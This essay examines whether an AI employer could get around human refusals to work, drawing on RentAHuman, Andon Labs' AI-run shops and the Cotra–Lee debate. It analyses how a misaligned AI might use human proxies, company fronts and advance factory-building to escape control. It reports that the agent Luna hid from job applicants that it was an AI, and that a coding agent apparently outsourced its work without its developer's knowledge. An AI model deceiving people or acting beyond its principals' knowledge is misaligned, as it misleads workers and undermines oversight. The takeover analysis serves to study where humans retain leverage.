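The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on February 1, 2026, as a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that need a body. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* reports that 130 people had signed up by the next morning. The total reached 1,000 a day later, another 145,000 people joined the day after that, and the total was 539,000 within two weeks. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, so about two thirds of them date from those first two weeks, when the site was in the news.

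Some of these people signed up only to look around. One was an Iranian lawyer, who wrote *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* for JURIST and joined mostly out of curiosity, to see the marketplace as a worker sees it.

Software can reach the site through an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. Through either channel, an agent can search the profiles by skill, location and hourly rate and book someone directly, or it can post a job and choose among the applicants. The platform holds the payment in escrow until the work is complete, then releases it to the worker. Nobody on the client's side has to approve any of these steps.

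Most of the jobs are small. JURIST lists checking whether a shop address exists, holding up a street sign for a photograph and watering a tree that looks dry. Semafor, drawing on reporting by WIRED, mentions a job counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. It also describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, detected that the beer was running low, and paid a person to deliver more. An AI employer running a data center would also have to find physical problems and hire people to fix them, but delivering beer needs no training, and almost anyone nearby could have done it.

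### Many applicants, few filled places

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar collected all 303 job posts publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026. Of these, 204 came through the web page, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. People can also use the API and MCP, so they may have written some of those 99 posts. But one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, and another told workers to send their results to an address on the client's computer, where only a program could collect them. Agents can also post through a web browser, so the number of automated posts may be above 99.

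One post can offer places to hundreds of workers, and together the 303 posts offered 12,049 places. RentAHuman's home page listed 12,049 "bounties," the site's word for job posts, which made the site look about 40 times busier than it was. Semafor's count of more than 11,000 job ads that month was probably a count of places too. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the posts offered less than $10.

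Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications, although their breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. Even the lower total is about two and a half applications per place. The median post attracted 29 applications. If that post had one place, all 29 applicants would have to refuse before the client needed to look further. Even if every one of the 50,953 applications came from a different person, more than 90 percent of the 539,000 people registered on the site had not applied for any of these jobs.

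Workers had filled only 295 of the places, or about 2.4 percent. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4 percent of the posts were at least partly filled, but that can't be right, because 168 of the 303 posts were still open and clients had cancelled another 50. They seem to have divided the number of filled places by the number of posts. Their breakdown by channel gives an even lower share of filled places, 0.8 percent.

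Only 37 posts had the status "completed," and in 35 of those nobody had filled a place. Clients can close a post by hand, so "completed" may only mean that the client lost interest. A client can also take the work without paying. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. A reporter also earned nothing in two days of trying that month, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Two people's experiences can't show how common unpaid work was, but they are consistent with the counts.

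A shortage of willing workers can't explain why so little work got done. Many clients were probably just curious about a new site, since 57 percent of the posts dated from its first few days. Some agents may have been unable to choose among applicants or check their submissions. The counts probably miss some finished work, because they leave out posts that clients deleted and presumably direct bookings. The counts are also from the site's third week, and the site may work much better now.

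The filled places are weak evidence about the jobs that matter most to an AI employer, because a client that can find 500 people to follow an Instagram page may still be unable to find someone to repair a transformer. Nine posts, mostly for social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the 295 filled places. RentAHuman's founders built it for physical errands, but about 92 percent of the posts allowed people to work from anywhere.

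Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a client was human. All but three of the 303 posts were labeled "human," including every post from the API and MCP channels. About 4.8 percent of views of the automated posts led to an application, compared with 5.5 percent for the others, but given the label, workers were probably not avoiding AI clients. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the automated posts had less appealing descriptions. People who join a site with this name must expect some of its clients to be AI agents, so hundreds of thousands of people evidently don't object to having an AI client. They have agreed to run errands for an AI, which is very different from agreeing to help one that threatens them.

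One account, under the name "Cursor Agent," posted seven jobs in software and design. It seems to have belonged to a coding assistant that was passing parts of its own work to people, possibly without the knowledge of the developer using it. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person wrote the posts. If the assistant did write them, it divided up its work on its own initiative, though on a small scale. Nothing suggests it was trying to hide the purpose of the work.

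### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the company told an agent named Luna to set up a profitable shop and gave it an internet connection, a company credit card and a $100,000 budget. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, and set the prices and opening hours. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna hired staff "because Luna knew that she needed them."

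Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. At that speed, an AI could replace a shop assistant within days. Luna did not always mention that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. It explained that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role." According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna did not tell its first two recruits at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss.

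Like Luna, the owners of the Newark foundry kept quiet about something that might have put recruits off, and they lost all 50 men when the men found out. Luna's secret had a milder effect. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), a part-time employee who had been at the shop since it opened said it was the easiest job he'd ever had and called his AI boss "a damn near non-entity." He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money.

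*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in August, Luna became the first AI known to have dismissed a human employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but then lost track of the policy and let the lateness continue. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* adds that Luna first proposed a formal warning, then recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

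People had also done some of the work of opening the shop. SFist reports that they signed the lease and helped with permits.

| Task | What Luna did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shop | Chose the design, stock, prices and hours | Signed the lease and helped with permits |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and made offers | Employed the staff and guaranteed their pay |
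| Spending | Bought goods with a corporate card | Supplied the card and the budget |
| Dismissal | Wrote the policy, gave warnings and recommended dismissal | Reminded Luna of the policy, reviewed its advice and told the employee |

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner." This bears somewhat on the idea that people could resist an AI employer by staying in their jobs and working badly. Luna knew about the lateness and had a rule against it, but did not penalize the employee for months. That weakness may not last. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December 2026 a screen in the shop listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, and a stronger model with a better memory would probably have acted sooner.

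Some of Luna's other mistakes involved work that had to be done on site. When it tried to hire a painter for the front of the shop, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because of the location menu on the review site Yelp. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff schedule and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in. For work like this, an AI that can recruit in a hundred countries still needs someone who can get to the site on time.

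The staff also depended on Luna. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty was willing to help but could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorized it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken. An AI employer that makes every decision itself can lose a day's work even when nobody refuses to work. It could avoid this by letting human managers make more decisions, but those managers would learn more about the business and could also refuse to work.

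### A café, a vending business and a laundromat

In mid-April, Andon Labs also put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired the staff and managed the stock, while human baristas made the coffee. By early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, an AI that managed a café. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame." They were supplying judgment as well as labor. If they had followed Mona's instructions without correcting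 them, the café would have run worse without anyone going on strike. Replacements who didn't know the kitchen might have unintentionally produced the same result.

Fortune (2026) reports that Mona's café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor protection agency. An AI can therefore manage people and meet a strict country's rules, at least with a human company behind it. Workers who judged it by their own conditions might have little to complain about.

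These agents have improved with practice and better software. In an earlier trial with Anthropic, an Andon Labs agent named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom at a loss, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost. After the two companies gave it a newer model and better tools, most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, The Next Web reports, although Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. People bargaining with such an AI could exploit its naivety, but counting on the same weakness in an AI able to threaten governments would be reckless.

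RentAHuman has begun trials of its own. Its investor Y Combinator's profile of the company, *RentAHuman*, mentions an AI-managed laundromat as one of several "live deployments" but gives no results. A laundromat would be a harder test than an errand, because somebody has to keep the machines working every day. According to the profile, RentAHuman also collects data for AI and robotics companies, such as recordings of household chores. People who sell these recordings are helping, perhaps without realizing it, to train robots that could later make a refusal to work ineffective.

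None of these accounts describes a strike or any other joint refusal to work for an AI. The staff at Andon Market have little reason to refuse, since a human company guarantees their pay and the work is harmless. Andon Labs could still test how the agent responds to a refusal, at little cost, by arranging for its staff to refuse a week of shifts without warning the agent. The agent might close the shop, raise the pay it offers, or start phoning new applicants, and a record of which it tried first would be better evidence than any available now.

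### Who the employer is in law

No legal system recognizes an AI agent as a person, so an agent cannot be a party to a contract. When an agent posts a job and somebody accepts, the worker's contract must be with someone else. JURIST lists the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account and the platform as candidates, but the law has not settled which it is. A worker who isn't paid may therefore not know whom to sue. This matters less for a $25 errand when the payment is held in escrow, but someone considering a year's work at a power station would probably want a contract with a company they could identify and sue.

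Andon Labs is the official employer of the staff at Luna's shop, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). A misaligned AI would need another company to fill that role, and the human allies in Karnofsky's essay could provide one by registering a business and signing what the AI told them to sign.

In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that gradually replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers, and then buys back its own stock until it has no owners. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice the change. To follow this route, an AI would first have to get control of a company that already had owners, money and a lawful business. Hiring a person to act as director of a new company looks easier. Some posts on RentAHuman already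 sought people to stand in for someone else, and they attracted applicants.

The worker's status is uncertain too. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled their routes, their fares and their access to the app. In January 2026 an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. JURIST's commentary argues that the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case that the person doing it is an employee. An AI employer that splits a job into small pieces with exact instructions could therefore strengthen its contractors' claim to be employees. If the claim succeeded, labor laws, including bans on replacement workers, might apply to the company behind the AI. If a labor board could find that company, it could then give it orders.

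### Where others could cut it off

An AI employer relies on businesses that can refuse to serve it, and the most important are probably those that move its money. RentAHuman takes payment through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Of the 303 posts in February, 290 offered dollars or euros and 13 offered cryptocurrency. If a bank closed the client's account, most of these payments would stop immediately. Workers' profiles also list cryptocurrency wallets, so an agent could try to pay them without a bank. But workers who accept that lose the protection of escrow unless the platform handles the payment, and they still have to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money to pay expenses such as rent.

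When the Iranian lawyer tried to register, the platform displayed a message that jobs were not available in his country, without citing any law. He argues that companies' automated checks often block far more than sanctions require, because they treat a whole nationality as a risk. This is unfair to workers in Iran, but the same caution could be useful against an AI employer. If a government banned payments to or from a dangerous AI, banks and platforms might refuse many suspicious clients without waiting for proof.

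Such a filter works only on what the site can detect. RentAHuman asked where workers lived, but it labeled almost every client as human. To enforce a ban on AI clients, platforms would have to verify who posts each job, which takes more effort than checking a country. RentAHuman had a team of three, according to its Y Combinator profile, and Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, citing WIRED, reports that it was handling disputes by hand.

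Mehta and Deshkumar propose that platforms limit how many jobs each account posts, require a person to approve large or expensive ones, and show workers which posts came from software. They also tested seven simple rules for screening the text of posts. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 posts, and the researchers judged that 51 of these sought something abusive, such as fraud. No such screening seemed to be in use. Screening the text would do little against an AI employer hiring for ordinary upkeep, because its advertisement for a pump technician would read like any other employer's.

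In February, all 99 posts from the API and MCP channels came from 28 accounts, so the platform could easily have blocked them. But a blocked agent could open new accounts, post through a web browser, or move to a larger freelancing site and pose as a human client. Mehta and Deshkumar point to research on anonymous online markets, which tend to reappear after the police close them because the buyers and sellers are still there. A platform ban would therefore delay an AI employer more than stop it, unless banks and other platforms joined in.

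Governments have more power over an employer that occupies a building. Andon Market has an address, a lease and an owner, so an official who wanted Luna to stop managing people could order Andon Labs to switch it off. An AI employer that needed power stations and data centers would have to keep a visible business at each one, or control the business that already ran it. It could conceal its online hiring much more easily. On RentAHuman, the account that posted 20 jobs in quick succession appeared under three names, including "User."

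## Expert estimates and industry data on work tied to one place

When a transformer fails at a power station in Ohio, somebody who can repair it has to go there. Willing applicants in other countries won't help an AI employer, however many there are, unless one of them can repair it and reach Ohio that week. This need for skilled workers on site is the most serious objection to the claim that worldwide hiring can defeat a refusal to work. The evidence is mostly experts' guesses and power-equipment manufacturers' figures, because nobody seems to have counted the people whose physical work keeps AI running.

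### How many people an AI would need

In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra defended her forecast that AI needing no human labor was roughly ten years away, and Lee defended his forecast of 50 years. Cotra had written in Planned Obsolescence that such AI might exist within five years. Lee put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and the chance of its never arriving at 10 or 20 percent. Six years earlier, he had watched sidewalk robots deliver lunch at a university and expected them to be everywhere soon. The robot company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profits have limited their spread. Cotra expects faster progress because she thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies.

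One recent result favors Cotra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's new model scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. But motors don't wear out in a simulation, and durability is one of Lee's main worries. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks. If it broke down for good after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000.

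A refusal to work could stop being effective well before AI can do without people entirely. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, an AI population that a thousand people could sustain. They would do unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would need tens of millions of people. Cotra said she was also imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the leftover tasks. Lee still disagreed, because those tasks are spread all over the world. Even if a robot does 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the other 1 percent.

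Lee's figure is a guess, and later in the conversation he said he didn't know whether the number was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guessed that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, she argued, an AI trying to take over might manage with a small group of coerced or willing people.

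The total alone gives workers little leverage. Fifty million people would be less than 2 percent of the world's workforce, so if anyone could do any of the jobs, more than 98 percent of workers would have to refuse before employers ran short. Lee's example of the mine matters more than his total because tying work to one place divides the world's workers into many small local pools. If a mine needs 200 people and only 1,000 nearby can do the work, it runs short when just over 800 refuse, however many miners there are in Australia.

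An AI employer could fly miners in from Australia, though housing outsiders at a remote mine is expensive, as American mine owners found in the 1880s. It could also buy its copper from another mine. A refusal at one mine therefore matters most when few other mines produce the same material. High-purity quartz used in chipmaking may be an example, since Planned Obsolescence notes that it comes from specialized mines.

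### Unskilled people with expert instructions

Directed labor could make the local pools much larger. In the earlier example, only 300 technicians could repair a certain machine. If an AI could talk any fit adult through the repair, the pool would include every such adult within driving distance who was willing to do the work, and the technicians' refusal would hardly matter.

Lee doubted that people would put up with being directed like this, and hoped they wouldn't. Many probably would if the pay was good and the work seemed harmless. Warehouse workers already spend whole shifts fetching goods on instructions from a voice in a headset, and an employee at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco called working for an AI the easiest job he'd ever had. Neither example shows whether people would take instructions from an AI they believed was dangerous.

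Skill is probably a bigger obstacle. A beginner whom an AI tells where to weld still lacks a steady hand. Someone with no training also can't catch the AI's mistakes. The baristas in Stockholm knew that eggs would probably explode in the oven, but a person on their first day at a substation might not know that following an instruction would kill them.

Neither Cotra nor Lee cites a trial of directed labor on real repairs. It would be easy to run one by having untrained people replace a failed pump or server by following an AI's instructions, then comparing their time and errors with a technician's.

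### Knowledge that workers never wrote down

An AI can pass on only the information it has, and skilled workers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which they have learned on the job and never written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular chipmaking machine needs to prevent a particular problem. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories.

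Cotra answered that AI companies will already have trained their systems on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She also argued that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace a factory's staff, since this saves their wages but may not make the machines run much faster. The interviewer, Clara Collier, replied that a shortage of trained people seems to be holding back new factories. Lee agreed that building more factories would be profitable, and thought the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge might be the main obstacle.

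Cotra's first answer depends partly on the technicians who have the knowledge. To train an AI on what they do, a company would probably have to record them at work or let the AI practice in the factory. Technicians who wanted to keep their leverage would have to object to that training years before they had any other reason to strike.

Her second answer requires time. An advanced chip spends months in the factory, so some experiments would take months to give a result. An AI could wait if its existing chips would last for several years.

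Lee's thought experiment also makes the problem harder than a strike would, because strikers don't vanish. A few technicians who accepted a fortune to teach their replacements could pass on much of what nobody had written down, although someone who knew only one machine couldn't help with the others.

### The factories that make turbines

Data centers need enormous amounts of electricity, and a few companies make the equipment that generates it. Ben Carroll, who coordinates organizing for the Southern Workers Assembly, a labor group in the American South, argued in Jacobin (2026) that this gives factory workers powerful leverage over the building of data centers. A gas turbine can weigh more than 400 tons and power a modest city. According to Carroll, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make more than 75 percent of all gas turbines, and their main American plants employ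 over 2,500, around 1,500 and over 500 people, respectively. Manufacturers generally build turbines to order, delivery takes more than a year, and orders already extend into 2030.

The companies' announcements about these plants give no market shares, so the only support for the 75 percent figure is Carroll's own statement. His workforce figures are roughly right but partly mislabeled. GE Vernova (2025) said it had more than 2,500 workers across South Carolina, including engineers and other specialists, so the number of factory-floor workers in Greenville must be lower. The North Carolina Department of Commerce (2024) counted more than 1,250 Siemens Energy employees in Charlotte, which makes 1,500 plausible two years later.

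The figure for Mitsubishi's plant in Savannah, Georgia, may be an old forecast. When the plant opened in 2011, Turbomachinery Magazine's *Phase one of Mitsubishi Savannah facility inaugurated* reported that the company expected it to provide more than 500 jobs. Power Technology reports that the plant assembled new turbines for a Georgia power station, so it is in production.

The Charlotte plant is a bigger problem for Carroll's argument. Siemens Energy stopped making gas turbines there in 2020 and now makes them in Berlin, according to Trade and Industry Development's *Siemens Energy to Invest $421 Million Throughout N.C* (2026). Carroll mentions the stoppage but still counts the plant among the main turbine factories. In February 2026 the company expected to ship the first new turbines from Charlotte in two to three years, so a strike there now would delay the restart but wouldn't interrupt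 deliveries.

When Siemens Energy stopped building turbines in Charlotte, it used the space to service turbines already installed around the United States. A stoppage there could also leave existing power stations waiting for repairs, which might hurt an AI employer sooner than a shortage of new turbines.

Carroll's 75 percent also covers the companies' worldwide sales, and they have factories in other countries. Savannah was Mitsubishi's first gas turbine plant outside Japan, according to Mitsubishi Power Systems Americas' *Mitsubishi Power Systems to Dedicate North American Gas Turbine Manufacturing Facility*. If every worker at the three American plants walked out, production in Germany and Japan could continue unless workers there joined them.

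### How fast an employer could get around them

An employer facing a strike could move production, but building or converting a factory takes years. Siemens spent $350 million doubling the size of its Charlotte factory to make gas turbines, according to Assembly Magazine. Mitsubishi started from an empty site in Savannah after a search that began in late 2007, according to the Office of Governor Sonny Perdue. Axios' *German energy giant to create hundreds of new jobs across North Carolina* (2024) includes a spokesperson's dates for Siemens Energy's later plan to make large transformers in Charlotte.

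| Project | Start | Production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine factory in Charlotte | Construction began October 2010 | Full output expected April 2012 | 18 months |
| Turbine factory in Savannah | Site search began late 2007 | Turbine assembly planned for 2012 | 4 to 5 years |
| Transformer factory in Charlotte | Announced February 2024 | First transformers planned for early 2026 | About 2 years |
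| Restart of turbine production in Charlotte | Announced February 2026 | First deliveries expected in 2028 or 2029 | 2 to 3 years |

Most of the production dates are plans, and projects often run late. The restart is the most discouraging example for an employer in a hurry, because Siemens Energy already had the building and had kept its ability to make turbines. A new factory would come too late to break a strike that lasted a few months. But an AI employer that expected a strike could start building one in another country years in advance, when nobody had a reason to object.

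Training can be faster than construction. Mitsubishi planned to begin hiring in Savannah in early 2010 and to make its first components there as early as that fall. A state program would teach recruits to assemble and service turbines. On that schedule, new workers could learn to make some parts in less than a year, at least with experienced instructors from Japan or elsewhere.

Expanding a skilled workforce is slower. Clemson University's *Powering the future* describes more than 40 joint projects with GE Vernova in a single year, most of them meant to produce engineers. The company planned to add 650 jobs in Greenville over 2025 and 2026. At that rate, replacing 2,500 people would take more than seven years, although a company facing a strike would surely hire faster and accept less qualified people.

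Money would be a smaller problem than time. The new jobs at Siemens Energy in Charlotte were to pay an average of $87,036, about 3 percent more than the county's average salary, according to Axios. At that rate, doubling the pay of all 4,500 workers in Carroll's figures would cost about $390 million a year. Carroll reports that GE Vernova's data center business alone brought in $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A large pay premium could attract retired turbine builders or people from rival factories, and it could win back some strikers, but it wouldn't increase the total number of experienced workers.

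Stockpiles of new turbines are probably small because manufacturers build them to order. A rich buyer might instead get a turbine meant for someone else. Carroll says the White House was considering moving American data center companies ahead of GE Vernova's foreign customers. An AI employer could also try to pay another buyer for its place in the queue. It could avoid the wait by using smaller turbines adapted from jet engines, as many companies already do.

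An AI employer could also keep using the turbines already in operation, as long as people maintained them. A strike by turbine builders would mainly prevent growth, like the Swedish electricians' refusal to connect Tesla's chargers.

Workers who make large transformers have a similar opportunity, but production is spreading. Carroll describes a cluster of plants from southern Virginia to northwestern South Carolina. The Office of the Governor of Georgia has announced an expansion there by Virginia Transformer, the largest American-owned maker of power transformers. In *GE Vernova to spend $34.5M expanding Louisiana transformer manufacturing capacity*, Lutz (November 2026) reported another expansion well outside the cluster. A refusal limited to the Carolinas and Virginia would leave both plants running.

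Turbine production may become more concentrated instead. There are plans to triple the Greenville factory's output to 80 turbines a year, according to the SC Daily Gazette, after which a strike there would delay far more turbines than it would now. The workers would first have to organize, and Carroll's group has only begun to build a network of activists in the power equipment industry. The group hopes to win concessions on automation and the climate, and those demands are easier to settle than a demand to turn off an AI.

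### Where worldwide hiring helps least

Most online work, unlike work in a turbine factory, is not tied to one place. An AI can hire someone in another country or do the job itself. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this work AI could do, using 240 projects that people, mostly freelancers, had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the original instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result and whether it met the instructions as well as the human version did.

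In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best result at 15.8 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 that November.

Suppose an AI employer needs 1,000 projects like these and 100 repairs at power stations. If it can do 2.5 percent of the projects itself, it must hire people for the other 975, and the repairs make up 9 percent of its hiring. At 41.3 percent, it hires people for 587 projects. At 95 percent, it hires them for only 50, and the repairs make up two thirds of its hiring. As AI improves, a larger share of the human labor the employer still needs is therefore tied to particular places, where recruiting in a hundred countries helps least.

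An AI still can't do much of the online work it can hire people to do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved physical work, such as local photography, or dealing with other people, so the 41.3 percent figure doesn't apply to all freelance work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored an average of 65 percent on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

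AI may also be creating some online work for people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

Unskilled errands are a harder test of the overlap argument, because they must be done on site but almost anyone can do them. An agent that needed beer delivered to a convention couldn't use applicants in Manila, but it still found someone to deliver it. A website that recruits worldwide also recruits near the convention. If one adult in a thousand will run errands for an AI, a city with a million adults has a thousand such people, and 50 would remain even if 95 percent of them later refused.

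There is little evidence on how quickly people accept errands, because most RentAHuman jobs in the February sample had no fixed location. Luna's quick hiring of shop assistants in San Francisco is more useful evidence, because these were regular jobs that people had to do in person.

Workers whose jobs are tied to one place therefore have leverage only if few people nearby can do the work and the employer can't wait for someone to travel. Work at remote mines and complicated repairs may meet both conditions, but moving boxes in a city meets neither. Directed labor would weaken workers' leverage further by letting unskilled local people do some of the technicians' work.

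Some skilled work tied to one site also requires very few people. Plant Yates, a gas power station in Georgia, will have about 75 full-time employees after an expansion, according to GPB (2025). The new turbines alone will provide 1.3 gigawatts, enough for a very large data center. A staff of 75 could easily organize a refusal. But paying 75 replacements a million dollars each would cost only $75 million a year, and an AI employer could search every country for people who had run a similar plant and were willing to move to Georgia.
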